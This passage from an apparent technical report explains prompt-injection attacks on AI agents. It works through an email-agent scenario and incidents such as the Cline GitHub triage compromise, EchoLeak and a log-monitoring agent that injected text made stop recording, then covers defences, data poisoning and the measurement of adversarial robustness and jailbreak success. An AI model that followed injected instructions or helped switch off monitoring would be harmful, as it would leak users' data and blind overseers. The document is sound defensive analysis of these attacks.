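David C concludes that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers current language models "inherently confusable". People are confusable too, and fraudsters talk bank clerks into making transfers. Banks manage this risk partly by limiting what one clerk can do, and David C recommends similar limits for language models. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool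 for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### An agent that reads and sends email

Suppose Maria asks an agent to summarise her new emails and reply to anyone who asks when Thursday's meeting starts. In one of the emails, a stranger tells AI assistants to send a pancake recipe to Maria's whole team.

1. Maria gives the agent access to her inbox and permission to send email in her name. All of its authority comes from her.
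2. The agent fetches the emails, and the stranger's text enters the prompt. The stranger still has no more power than anyone else who knows Maria's address.
3. The model generates the agent's next action. If that action is to send the recipe, the stranger has chosen it. This is where authority passes from Maria to the attacker.
4. The email program checks whether the agent may send email for Maria. It may, so the recipe goes out.

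Nobody stole a password. The email program correctly checked whose account the agent was using, but it does not check who chose the action. The agent could have used the same access to send the stranger a confidential contract.

To steal the contract, an attacker would need an agent that reads text from strangers, has access to something valuable and can pass it on. The attack fails if the agent lacks any one of these. An agent that could read Maria's email but not send any might still produce a misleading summary, but the attacker would not get the contract.

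An assistant can also leak private data through channels other than email. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a flaw that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant, Gemini. An attacker could put instructions in a calendar invitation. When the recipient later asked Gemini an innocent question about their schedule, it wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar entry. Under many companies' settings, the attacker could read that entry. Google has since fixed the flaw.

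### The Cline incident of February 2026

Cline makes an AI agent for programmers. In December 2025 it set up Claude, Anthropic's language model, to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Claude could run commands on the computer that did the sorting. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, calls this "functionally equivalent" to giving every GitHub user the same ability.

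The sorting job could not change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the nightly job that published new versions. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could therefore get into the nightly job and reach the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the credential that was still active to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program.

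The altered version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Rizwan reports no access to user data, but whoever held the credential could have published something much worse. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. This is plausible, because a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* gives Cline around 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. Fewer machines may have been affected, since the same machine can download a program more than once.

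Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained the credential but does not say this is what happened. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one problem report whose title contained injected instructions, while the AI Incident Database records only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. Prompt injection is therefore the likely cause, but the company has not confirmed it.

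Cline removed the sorting job and decided that similar automation in future would not be able to run commands. It stopped using shared storage in any job that handles publishing credentials, and replaced the long-lived credential with a method that ties each release to a record of how it was made. Staff must now check that cancelled credentials no longer work. These repairs reduce what an attacker gains when Claude fails to ignore injected instructions, but they don't make Claude any better at ignoring them.

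### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can train a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others, typically the operator over the user, and the user over documents and web pages. The training examples contain conflicts, such as an email that contradicts the user's request, and the model is rewarded for following the higher-ranking source. This method is related to adversarial training. It lets the agent keep all its tools, and most of the work is done before release.

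The training helps, but not enough to rely on. Developers' own figures for attack success have fallen slightly, but according to Bengio and colleagues, attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, warns that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks may fail against attacks adapted to them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated. Developers should therefore consider how varied their attacks are as well as how many they have.

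Ranking also depends on knowing where the text came from. The pasted contract arrives with the user's rank, although a stranger wrote it.

### Filtering what goes in and comes out

An input classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks text before the main model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier handles rewording better but also blocks some harmless text. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and the classifier catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of 10,000 emails, it would probably catch the one attack but would also flag about 100 harmless emails. If it deleted everything it flagged, a person who gets 200 emails a day would lose about two harmless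 ones daily.

Output classifiers, which check what the model produces, work better against jailbreaks than injections. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous however the user obtained them, so a classifier can recognise the harm from the answer alone, but an email with a contract attached looks the same whether the user or a stranger wanted it sent. Newer systems therefore check the cause of an action as well as its content. *CARI* mentions two, VIGIL and AttriGuard, that check actions before the agent carries them out, partly by working out whether untrusted text led to them.

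### Limiting what the agent may do

The Cline repairs are an example of limited permissions. In a simple version of the rule, which David C passes on from an online discussion between two programmers, a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. A stranger may not send email from Maria's account, so an agent may not do so while it is reading a stranger's email. The rule works even if the injection succeeds, because the email program enforces it regardless of what the text says.

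But permissions narrow enough to stop attacks may also stop legitimate work. An agent under David C's rule could not read a stranger's question about the meeting and answer it, which is half of what Maria wanted. The operator could have Maria approve each email instead, but people who approve dozens of messages a day may stop reading them.

Defences can make agents much worse at legitimate tasks. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of injection attacks on agents, tried a system called Progent, which lets developers write rules for each tool. On three of the four models measured, the agents' score for completing legitimate tasks fell by 64% to 75% of its original value. An agent that used to complete 60% of its tasks would then complete only 15% to 22%. Progent did not clearly reduce successful attacks, and the only added defence that measurably improved security was one built into the model. However,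 *INFUSE* used its own adaptation of Progent for agents that type commands, and a better set of rules might block more attacks and interfere less with legitimate tasks.

### Planning before reading: CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep untrusted text from choosing actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three components. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A "quarantined" language model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against security rules before every tool call.

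If Maria asks the agent to send Ana the report that Ben mentioned in his last email, the plan has four steps: open Ben's last email, find the name of the report, look up Ana's address, and send her the report. The privileged model writes all four steps before the agent opens any email, so nothing in Ben's email can add another. An attacker who controls Ben's account could still change the name of the report so that the agent picks a confidential file. The interpreter would detect that the file's name came from an untrusted email, and a rule could block the agent from sending Ana a file she has no right to read.

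Fixing the plan before the data comes in restores some of the separation that databases have. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with injected instructions, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than simpler measures such as marking untrusted text or limiting the agent's tools.

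*INFUSE* found no clear gain in security from a "CaMeL-style" defence, but the version it tested used only one part of CaMeL, a gate that checked an ordinary agent's commands. It left out the separate planner and the quarantined reader, so the agent still chose its actions after reading the untrusted text. The result is evidence against adding only the gate to an existing agent, and *INFUSE* does not apply this finding to the full design.

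CaMeL's main limitation is that some tasks cannot be planned in advance. If Maria says "do whatever Ben asks in his email", the plan depends on the email, and she has chosen to let Ben direct the agent. CaMeL also does not check whether the text is true. A false statement in Ben's email can still end up in a summary, because the plan calls for summarising the email.

FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity apply the same idea by attaching security labels to data as it moves through an agent and enforcing rules based on those labels. IsolateGPT does so by running untrusted extensions in separate compartments. All of these systems need someone to decide which sources to trust and which actions are risky, and a mistake in those rules makes the agent vulnerable to manipulation again.

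### When several layers fail together

Because every single defence has gaps, developers combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese: a threat that gets through a hole in one slice will probably hit the next. If three filters miss shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of attacks, and their failures are independent, then

share that gets through = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

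Three filters that each miss 10% would together let through only 0.1%. But this calculation is wrong if the filters share a weakness. Let *q* be the share of attacks that exploit the shared weakness and defeat every filter, and let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the shares of the remaining attacks that each filter misses. Then

share that gets through = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃

Suppose each of the three filters misses 10% of attacks, but 8% of all attacks exploit a weakness that all three share. About 8% of attacks then get through, 80 times as many as if the filters failed independently. A fourth filter of the same kind would hardly change this. A crude limit on permissions that stops only half of the attacks, but regardless of their wording, would reduce the figure to 4%. In practice the share of attacks that exploit the common weakness will not stay at 8%, because attackers who discover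 it will use it every time.

Language models that check other language models are likely to share their weaknesses. Clubic reports an example from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point, in which a company had AI agents search its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers put an instruction into data that ended up in the logs, and the agent that read it stopped recording their activity. The monitoring was supposed to catch attacks that other defences had missed, but the same kind of attack could switch it off.

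EchoLeak, the flaw that Reddy and Gujral studied, shows how defensive layers with different gaps can also fail together. An email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal information without the user clicking anything. Copilot had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a limit on the sites from which its interface could load content. One email got past all three because, once the classifier had failed, the attacker could dictate an answer that exploited the gaps in the other two. Those two might well have stopped an accidental leak, because nobody would have designed it to get past them.

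Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. The flaw's entry in GCVE (2025), a register of software flaws, lists no known exploitation. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) shows that another Copilot flaw received an almost identical official description in March 2026. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) reports that a researcher got round OpenAI's first fix for a data leak, and that a second was needed in December 2025. Such fixes close one route, but the systems still mix instructions with data. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, all through the same underlying flaw.

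Layers are still worth having if they fail for different reasons. Qi and colleagues list checks for each stage of an agent's work, including filters on inputs, verification of plans, permission gates on actions and tamper-evident logs. A permission gate in ordinary software does not depend on how a language model interprets a sentence, so adding one to a classifier gives more protection than adding a second classifier.

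### Persuasion and planted material

Text can also change a model's output without containing any instructions. A user may insist that a correct answer is wrong until the chatbot gives in, or jailbreak it by arguing that a forbidden request is justified. Training may contribute to the problem, because developers often use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Bengio and colleagues note that these ratings can be systematically flawed. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training will favour agreement over accuracy.

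A model that never changed its answer would be no better, like the classifier that still answers "2" when the digit has become a 7. The model should respond to good evidence and resist bad evidence. This is much harder to define and test than resistance to typing errors. Qi and colleagues note that persuasion, like planted instructions, can do more harm when the model is an agent.

False material planted online works in a similar way. Suppose a manufacturer publishes five favourable reviews of its kettle under different names, and a shopper asks an assistant to search the web for the most reliable kettle. Say that the chance of this kettle being the best is 20% before reading any reviews, or odds of 1 to 4, and that a favourable review is twice as likely if the kettle really is the best. Each independent review doubles the odds:

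odds after *n* independent reviews = (1 ÷ 4) × 2ⁿ

Five independent reviews would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If all five come from one source, they should count as one review, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The manufacturer therefore benefits from hiding that the reviews have a common author. A language model does not literally perform this calculation, but any reader that treats five copies as five independent reviews will make the same mistake.

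Graf and colleagues studied claims of this kind in training data, where the text has to get through filtering and months may pass before anyone uses the model. A page that an assistant finds in a search can affect the answer immediately. Defences against prompt injection do little against such a page, because it contains no instruction for the model to rank lower, and CaMeL would carry out the plan to search and summarise as the shopper asked. An assistant that names its sources at least lets the shopper check who is behind them.

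Some assistants keep a memory of past conversations, and IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* describes how a web page or email can plant a false fact there. The assistant may use that fact weeks later in an unrelated conversation, and the user may not know where it came from. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia told IT Pro that researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning far more often than attackers have used it.

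Attackers also plant material in the tools that people download for their agents. Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks, analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, it found prompt injection or misleading tool descriptions in 22% of the flagged MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside services) and 26% of the flagged "skills" (packages that teach an agent a task). These percentages cover only components that Ox Security already considered suspicious, so they do not measure how common the problem is among all tools. Ranking sources does little against a malicious skill, because the user installed it so that the agent would follow its instructions.

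## Measuring worst-case error: attacks, probabilities and proofs

A buyer who wants to know how well a model withstands attack needs its worst-case error, which is much harder to measure than ordinary accuracy. Testers can attack the model, try random changes, or look for a proof that no allowed change causes an error. These methods produce different kinds of figures, which are easy to confuse.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

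Ordinary error is the share of test images a model gets wrong when it is run once on each. Robust error, the worst-case error defined earlier, is the share of test images for which any allowed version, including the original, makes the model err. Robust accuracy is the remaining share.

Suppose a test has five images and allows 100 versions of each. A model gets every version of the first two images right, but errs on one altered version of the third, 30 altered versions of the fourth and all 100 versions of the fifth. Its ordinary error on the originals is 20%. On versions picked at random, it errs 131 times in 500, or about 26%. Its robust error is 60%, because an attacker who can search needs only one bad version of an image, and three of the five images have at least one.

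*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this average with the largest loss on any input the model could meet, which matters more if a single catastrophic mistake is unacceptable. Nobody can search every possible input, and measuring the loss would also require knowing the right answer to each one. Robust error avoids both problems because it covers only inputs close to test images with known labels. But a robust accuracy of 70% does not show whether the errors on the other 30% are harmless.

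### Why a failed attack proves little

Even a single image has far too many allowed changes to test one by one. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) puts the number for one MNIST digit at more than 10²⁰⁰. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves every case quickly.

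Testers therefore attack the model and count the images on which the attack fails. A successful attack settles the matter for that image. After a failed one, either no harmful change exists or the attack missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a proof that covers some of the images gives a lower bound:

proven accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

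*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested one MNIST network for which the two bounds nearly meet. Its developers had trained it to make its robustness easier to prove, and had proved a worst-case accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their own attack left it with an accuracy of 96.38%. Croce and Hein's attacks lowered that to 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Such a small gap is unusual. According to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, proofs often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks that were not trained to make proofs easier.

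More test images do not solve the problem. In an ordinary test, the measured error is as likely to be a little too high as too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. Uesato and colleagues point out that robust error measured by attack is biased in one direction, because an attack can miss errors but cannot invent them. They call the shortfall "obscurity":

obscurity = true robust error − robust error measured with one attack

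Nobody can calculate obscurity directly, because the true robust error is unknown. But a tester can ask whether the attack would have found any weaknesses that existed. For many published defences, the attack would have missed them.

### Defences that fell to better attacks

Many attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to a multiple of 32 before the network reads it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push the value across a rounding boundary and cause an error.

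Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven hid the gradient. The developers of all nine had claimed, without proof, that their defences were robust against attackers who can see the whole model. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. If a step such as rounding had no usable gradient, they used the gradient of a similar, smooth step instead. If a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

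Uesato and colleagues reached similar results with an attack that needs no gradient. It nudges the image in random directions, measures how the network's scores change, and uses those changes to choose where to move the image. Accuracy fell from 75% under the original test to below 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for an ImageNet defence. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network stayed close to its earlier 47%.

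Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of a hidden gradient. One is that a one-step attack does better than a search of many steps. Another is that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five signs do not cover every case.

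Researchers also recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published guidelines for such tests, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with one. However, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got round all of them using only known techniques. The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The result shows that a paper's claim to have used an adaptive attack is weak evidence of a thorough test. It does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas.

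One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest numbers in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image alter which numbers are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless for guiding an attack. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks by Croce and Hein reduced the same network's accuracy to 18.5%, and RobustBench later listed it at 7.4% after further improvements in the attacks.

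### What AutoAttack repairs

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could test a defence without tuning the attack. The usual search, projected gradient descent, takes steps of a fixed size, and a badly chosen size makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves them and resumes from the best point found so far.

Another weakness appears when a network is extremely confident. If the probability of the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000, which would not change any of its answers. AutoAttack therefore adds a search that uses a different loss. In its basic form, with *z*ᵧ for the score of the correct class, *z*ₒ for the highest score among the other classes, and *z*₁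 and *z*₃ for the highest and third-highest scores overall,

loss = −(*z*ᵧ − *z*ₒ) ÷ (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. The choice of loss can determine the result. One defended CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy when the search used the ordinary loss and 0.00% when it used a version of the new loss.

AutoAttack also includes two older attacks, one that looks for the smallest change that causes an error and one that searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Against k-Winners-Take-All, the smallest-change attack had no effect, while the random search alone cut accuracy to 20.44%.

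Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models that always give the same answer to the same input. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For Mądry and colleagues' method, it was only three points on CIFAR-10.

Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore excluded three kinds of network from RobustBench: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that give random answers, and those that run their own optimisation before answering. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, partly because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack. A good AutoAttack score is best read as an upper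 bound on a network's robustness, because a stronger attack might lower it.

### A guarantee from random noise

A proof can end this contest between attackers and defenders, at least for one class of changes. Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a certified radius, a distance around an input within which the answer cannot change. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*.

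Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a radius this guarantees. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and *p*₂ the probability that it gives the runner-up. Then

certified radius = (*σ* ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If *σ* is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would raise it to about 1.16.

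The reason is easiest to see with two classes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary lies directly across the attacker's path, and every copy beyond it is misclassified. If 10% of the cloud is past the boundary, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is 0.64 when *σ* is 0.5. The attacker has to move the centre that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side and the majority changes. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

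Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of about 163 to one colour value, or of about 5 to each of 1,000 values. RobustBench's main ImageNet test allows a change of 4 to every value. For an image with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, changing every value by 4 gives a distance of about 6, far outside the radius. A certificate for one measure of distance may therefore guarantee little under another.

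Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They made the estimates cautious enough that the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even if the network classifies all 100,000 copies the same way, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8*σ*, because the network might classify other noisy copies differently.

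The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Noise (*σ*) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

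More noise allows a larger radius but also hides more of the image, which lowers ordinary accuracy. In daily use the system can work with far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per image, but it declined to answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force it to decline more often. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, smoothing may certify the mistake.

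### Proof by formal verification

Formal verification applies mathematical reasoning to the network itself. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible results of checking an input and its allowed changes: a proof that the network's answer stays the same, an example of a change that alters it, or no conclusion.

A conservative verifier calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network's first layer could take, uses these ranges to calculate those for the second layer, and continues to the last. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, the proof is complete. However, the ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units always output the same number, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the ranges has to allow for anything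 from −2 to 2. The excess grows from layer to layer, so the verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

An exact verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. In a common type of network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If the allowed changes could put *n* units in either state, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units. Good tools rule out many cases without checking each one, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the time needed still grows exponentially.

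In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods could handle networks with about 100,000 activations (the numbers that units output), and only if developers had trained the networks in a way that limited their abilities. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) reports that tools that check the inputs close to a given one can handle networks with thousands of neurons. Verification researchers hold an annual competition on hardware of equal cost, which makes progress easier to follow. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. These tools suit small networks, such as one that turns a few sensor readings into a steering command, and are nowhere near able to verify a leading language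 model.

### Why these guarantees do not yet cover open-ended language

Language poses another difficulty besides size. Smoothing depends on adding a little noise, such as making a pixel 1% brighter. A word cannot be changed by 1%, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text.

SmoothLLM, the first jailbreak defence with a formal certificate, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change and does not drop to zero at any fixed number. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that an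 attack fails with at least a certain probability once *k* characters have changed.

The new assumption is more realistic, but its numbers come from experiments with two kinds of attack. If someone invents a jailbreak that survives more changes, the certificate no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues' theorem avoids this weakness because it assumes nothing about the classifier or how the attacker searches. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) claims a guaranteed defence for any language model, including closed ones. Readers of such claims should check what the guarantee assumes about jailbreaks.

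It is also hard to state what a proof should cover. A certificate might cover changes to ten words, but a user can rewrite the whole request while keeping its meaning. There is also no formula for a harmless answer, whereas an image of a digit has a correct label. *Science of Safe AI* notes that verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. A developer could have another model judge the answers, but the proof would then depend on that model judging correctly.

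### One failure in a million

Another approach is to accept a few failures. A model *h* is probabilistically robust around an input *x* with correct answer *y* if only a small share *κ* of the allowed versions of the input, *U*(*x*), cause an error:

P(*h*(*x′*) ≠ *y*) ≤ *κ*, for *x′* drawn at random from *U*(*x*)

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a middle way between average-case training, which leaves models brittle, and worst-case training, which reduces accuracy. Learning a worst-case robust model can require an arbitrarily large amount of data, but the paper shows that learning a probabilistically robust one requires no more than ordinary learning.

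Random trials can estimate the share of failures, but they are bad at finding rare ones. If one change in a million causes an error, the chance that 10,000 random trials find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

If a system fails on average once in a million trials, a tester would need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which is 300 times the true rate.

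In the earlier example, coordinated shifts of 1,000 inputs made a linear road-sign classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the chance of that error is less than one in 10¹³⁸. Random testing would almost certainly miss this failure, but an attacker who knows the weights can cause it immediately.

Randomised smoothing also relies on random trials, but it gives a worst-case guarantee because it replaces the classifier's single answer with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. One misclassified copy cannot change the result of that vote. The guarantee does not cover the original classifier. Even if that classifier is right on 90% of noisy copies of an image, an attacker may still find an image close to the original that it gets wrong.

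Mu and Lim object that somebody has to choose and justify *κ*. A finite sample also cannot prove that the failure rate is below *κ*, so testers need a second figure for the chance that their conclusion is wrong. The result is a probability about a probability, which Mu and Lim consider confusing. They propose a measure based on standard hypothesis tests instead. Their objection is fair, but both figures can help an engineer who knows how often a system will run and how serious a failure would be.

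### Matching the measure to the decision

A failure rate under random changes is a suitable measure when nobody has a motive to cause failures and each failure does limited harm. If sensor noise makes a factory camera misread one image in a million, and the camera takes two million images a day, its owner can expect about two errors a day and decide whether that is acceptable. The estimate is reliable only if the noise in the test resembles the noise in the factory.

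If somebody could gain from a system's failure, testers should attack it. Such tests are most useful for ruling a system out. For example, a face-recognition lock that opens for a printed pattern is unfit for a bank vault, however rarely it fails by accident. If the attacks fail, the buyer needs to know how long the testers tried, what they knew about the defence and whether they designed their attacks specifically for it.

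Proof is worth the effort when even one error could be catastrophic and engineers can specify the changes that matter. It suits the small steering network better than a chatbot. The proof covers only the specified changes, so a car with a guarantee against errors caused by small changes in brightness still needs to be tested in snow.

### Local and "global" robustness

Most of these measures concern local robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines a model as locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same for every input within a distance *ε* of the original. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and on which it is locally robust. If the test images are a fair sample of those in use, robust accuracy is a good estimate for new images of the same kind, but it does not guarantee the result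 for any particular new image.

"Global" robustness covers all inputs, or all meaningful ones; the term does not refer to worldwide safety. In a common version, any two inputs within *ε* of each other must produce outputs that differ by no more than *δ*.

Global robustness is harder to verify because there is no fixed input to start from. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between several runs of the network, so a verifier has to consider two changing inputs at once. Global robustness can also be too strict a requirement, as Hornischer's chain of images from a 2 to a 7 showed. A confidence-based version applies only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, which would usually exempt an image halfway between a 2 and a 7. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, earlier tools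 for this version could handle at most tens of neurons.

Statistical methods can cover a wider range of inputs, but with less certainty. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe the meaningful inputs with a program that generates them at random, then estimate the network's robustness across them. Their sampling method concentrates on rare failures, so it needs much less time than plain random trials. The guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and only for the kinds of input that the program can generate.

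## Measuring language models: success rates, repeated attempts and attacker effort

Any text at all can be an input to a language model, so testers cannot search every permitted change, and the proofs that work for small networks are out of reach. They attack the model instead and report how often they succeed. The usual figure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successes ÷ attacks

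It is often unclear what counts as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published success rates are calculated per goal. A goal is a harmful request, such as asking for help with a phishing website, and a tester may make hundreds of attempts at it before recording a single success or failure.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. If 67 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 50 of the requests, the success rate is 6.7% per attempt and 50% per request. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the model look much safer.

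To interpret a success rate, a reader has to know which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they made at each goal, what counted as a success, who judged the answers, and how the model was configured. The configuration includes the operator's instructions, any filters, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a comparison between jailbreaking methods that were allowed different numbers of attempts. An earlier paper reported success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request while the older one had a single attempt. A method that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

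### How a small chance grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 6.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. With a hundred attempts, it is 99.9%. An attacker usually needs only one success, so a service that allows unlimited attempts can be poorly protected even when the success rate per attempt sounds low.

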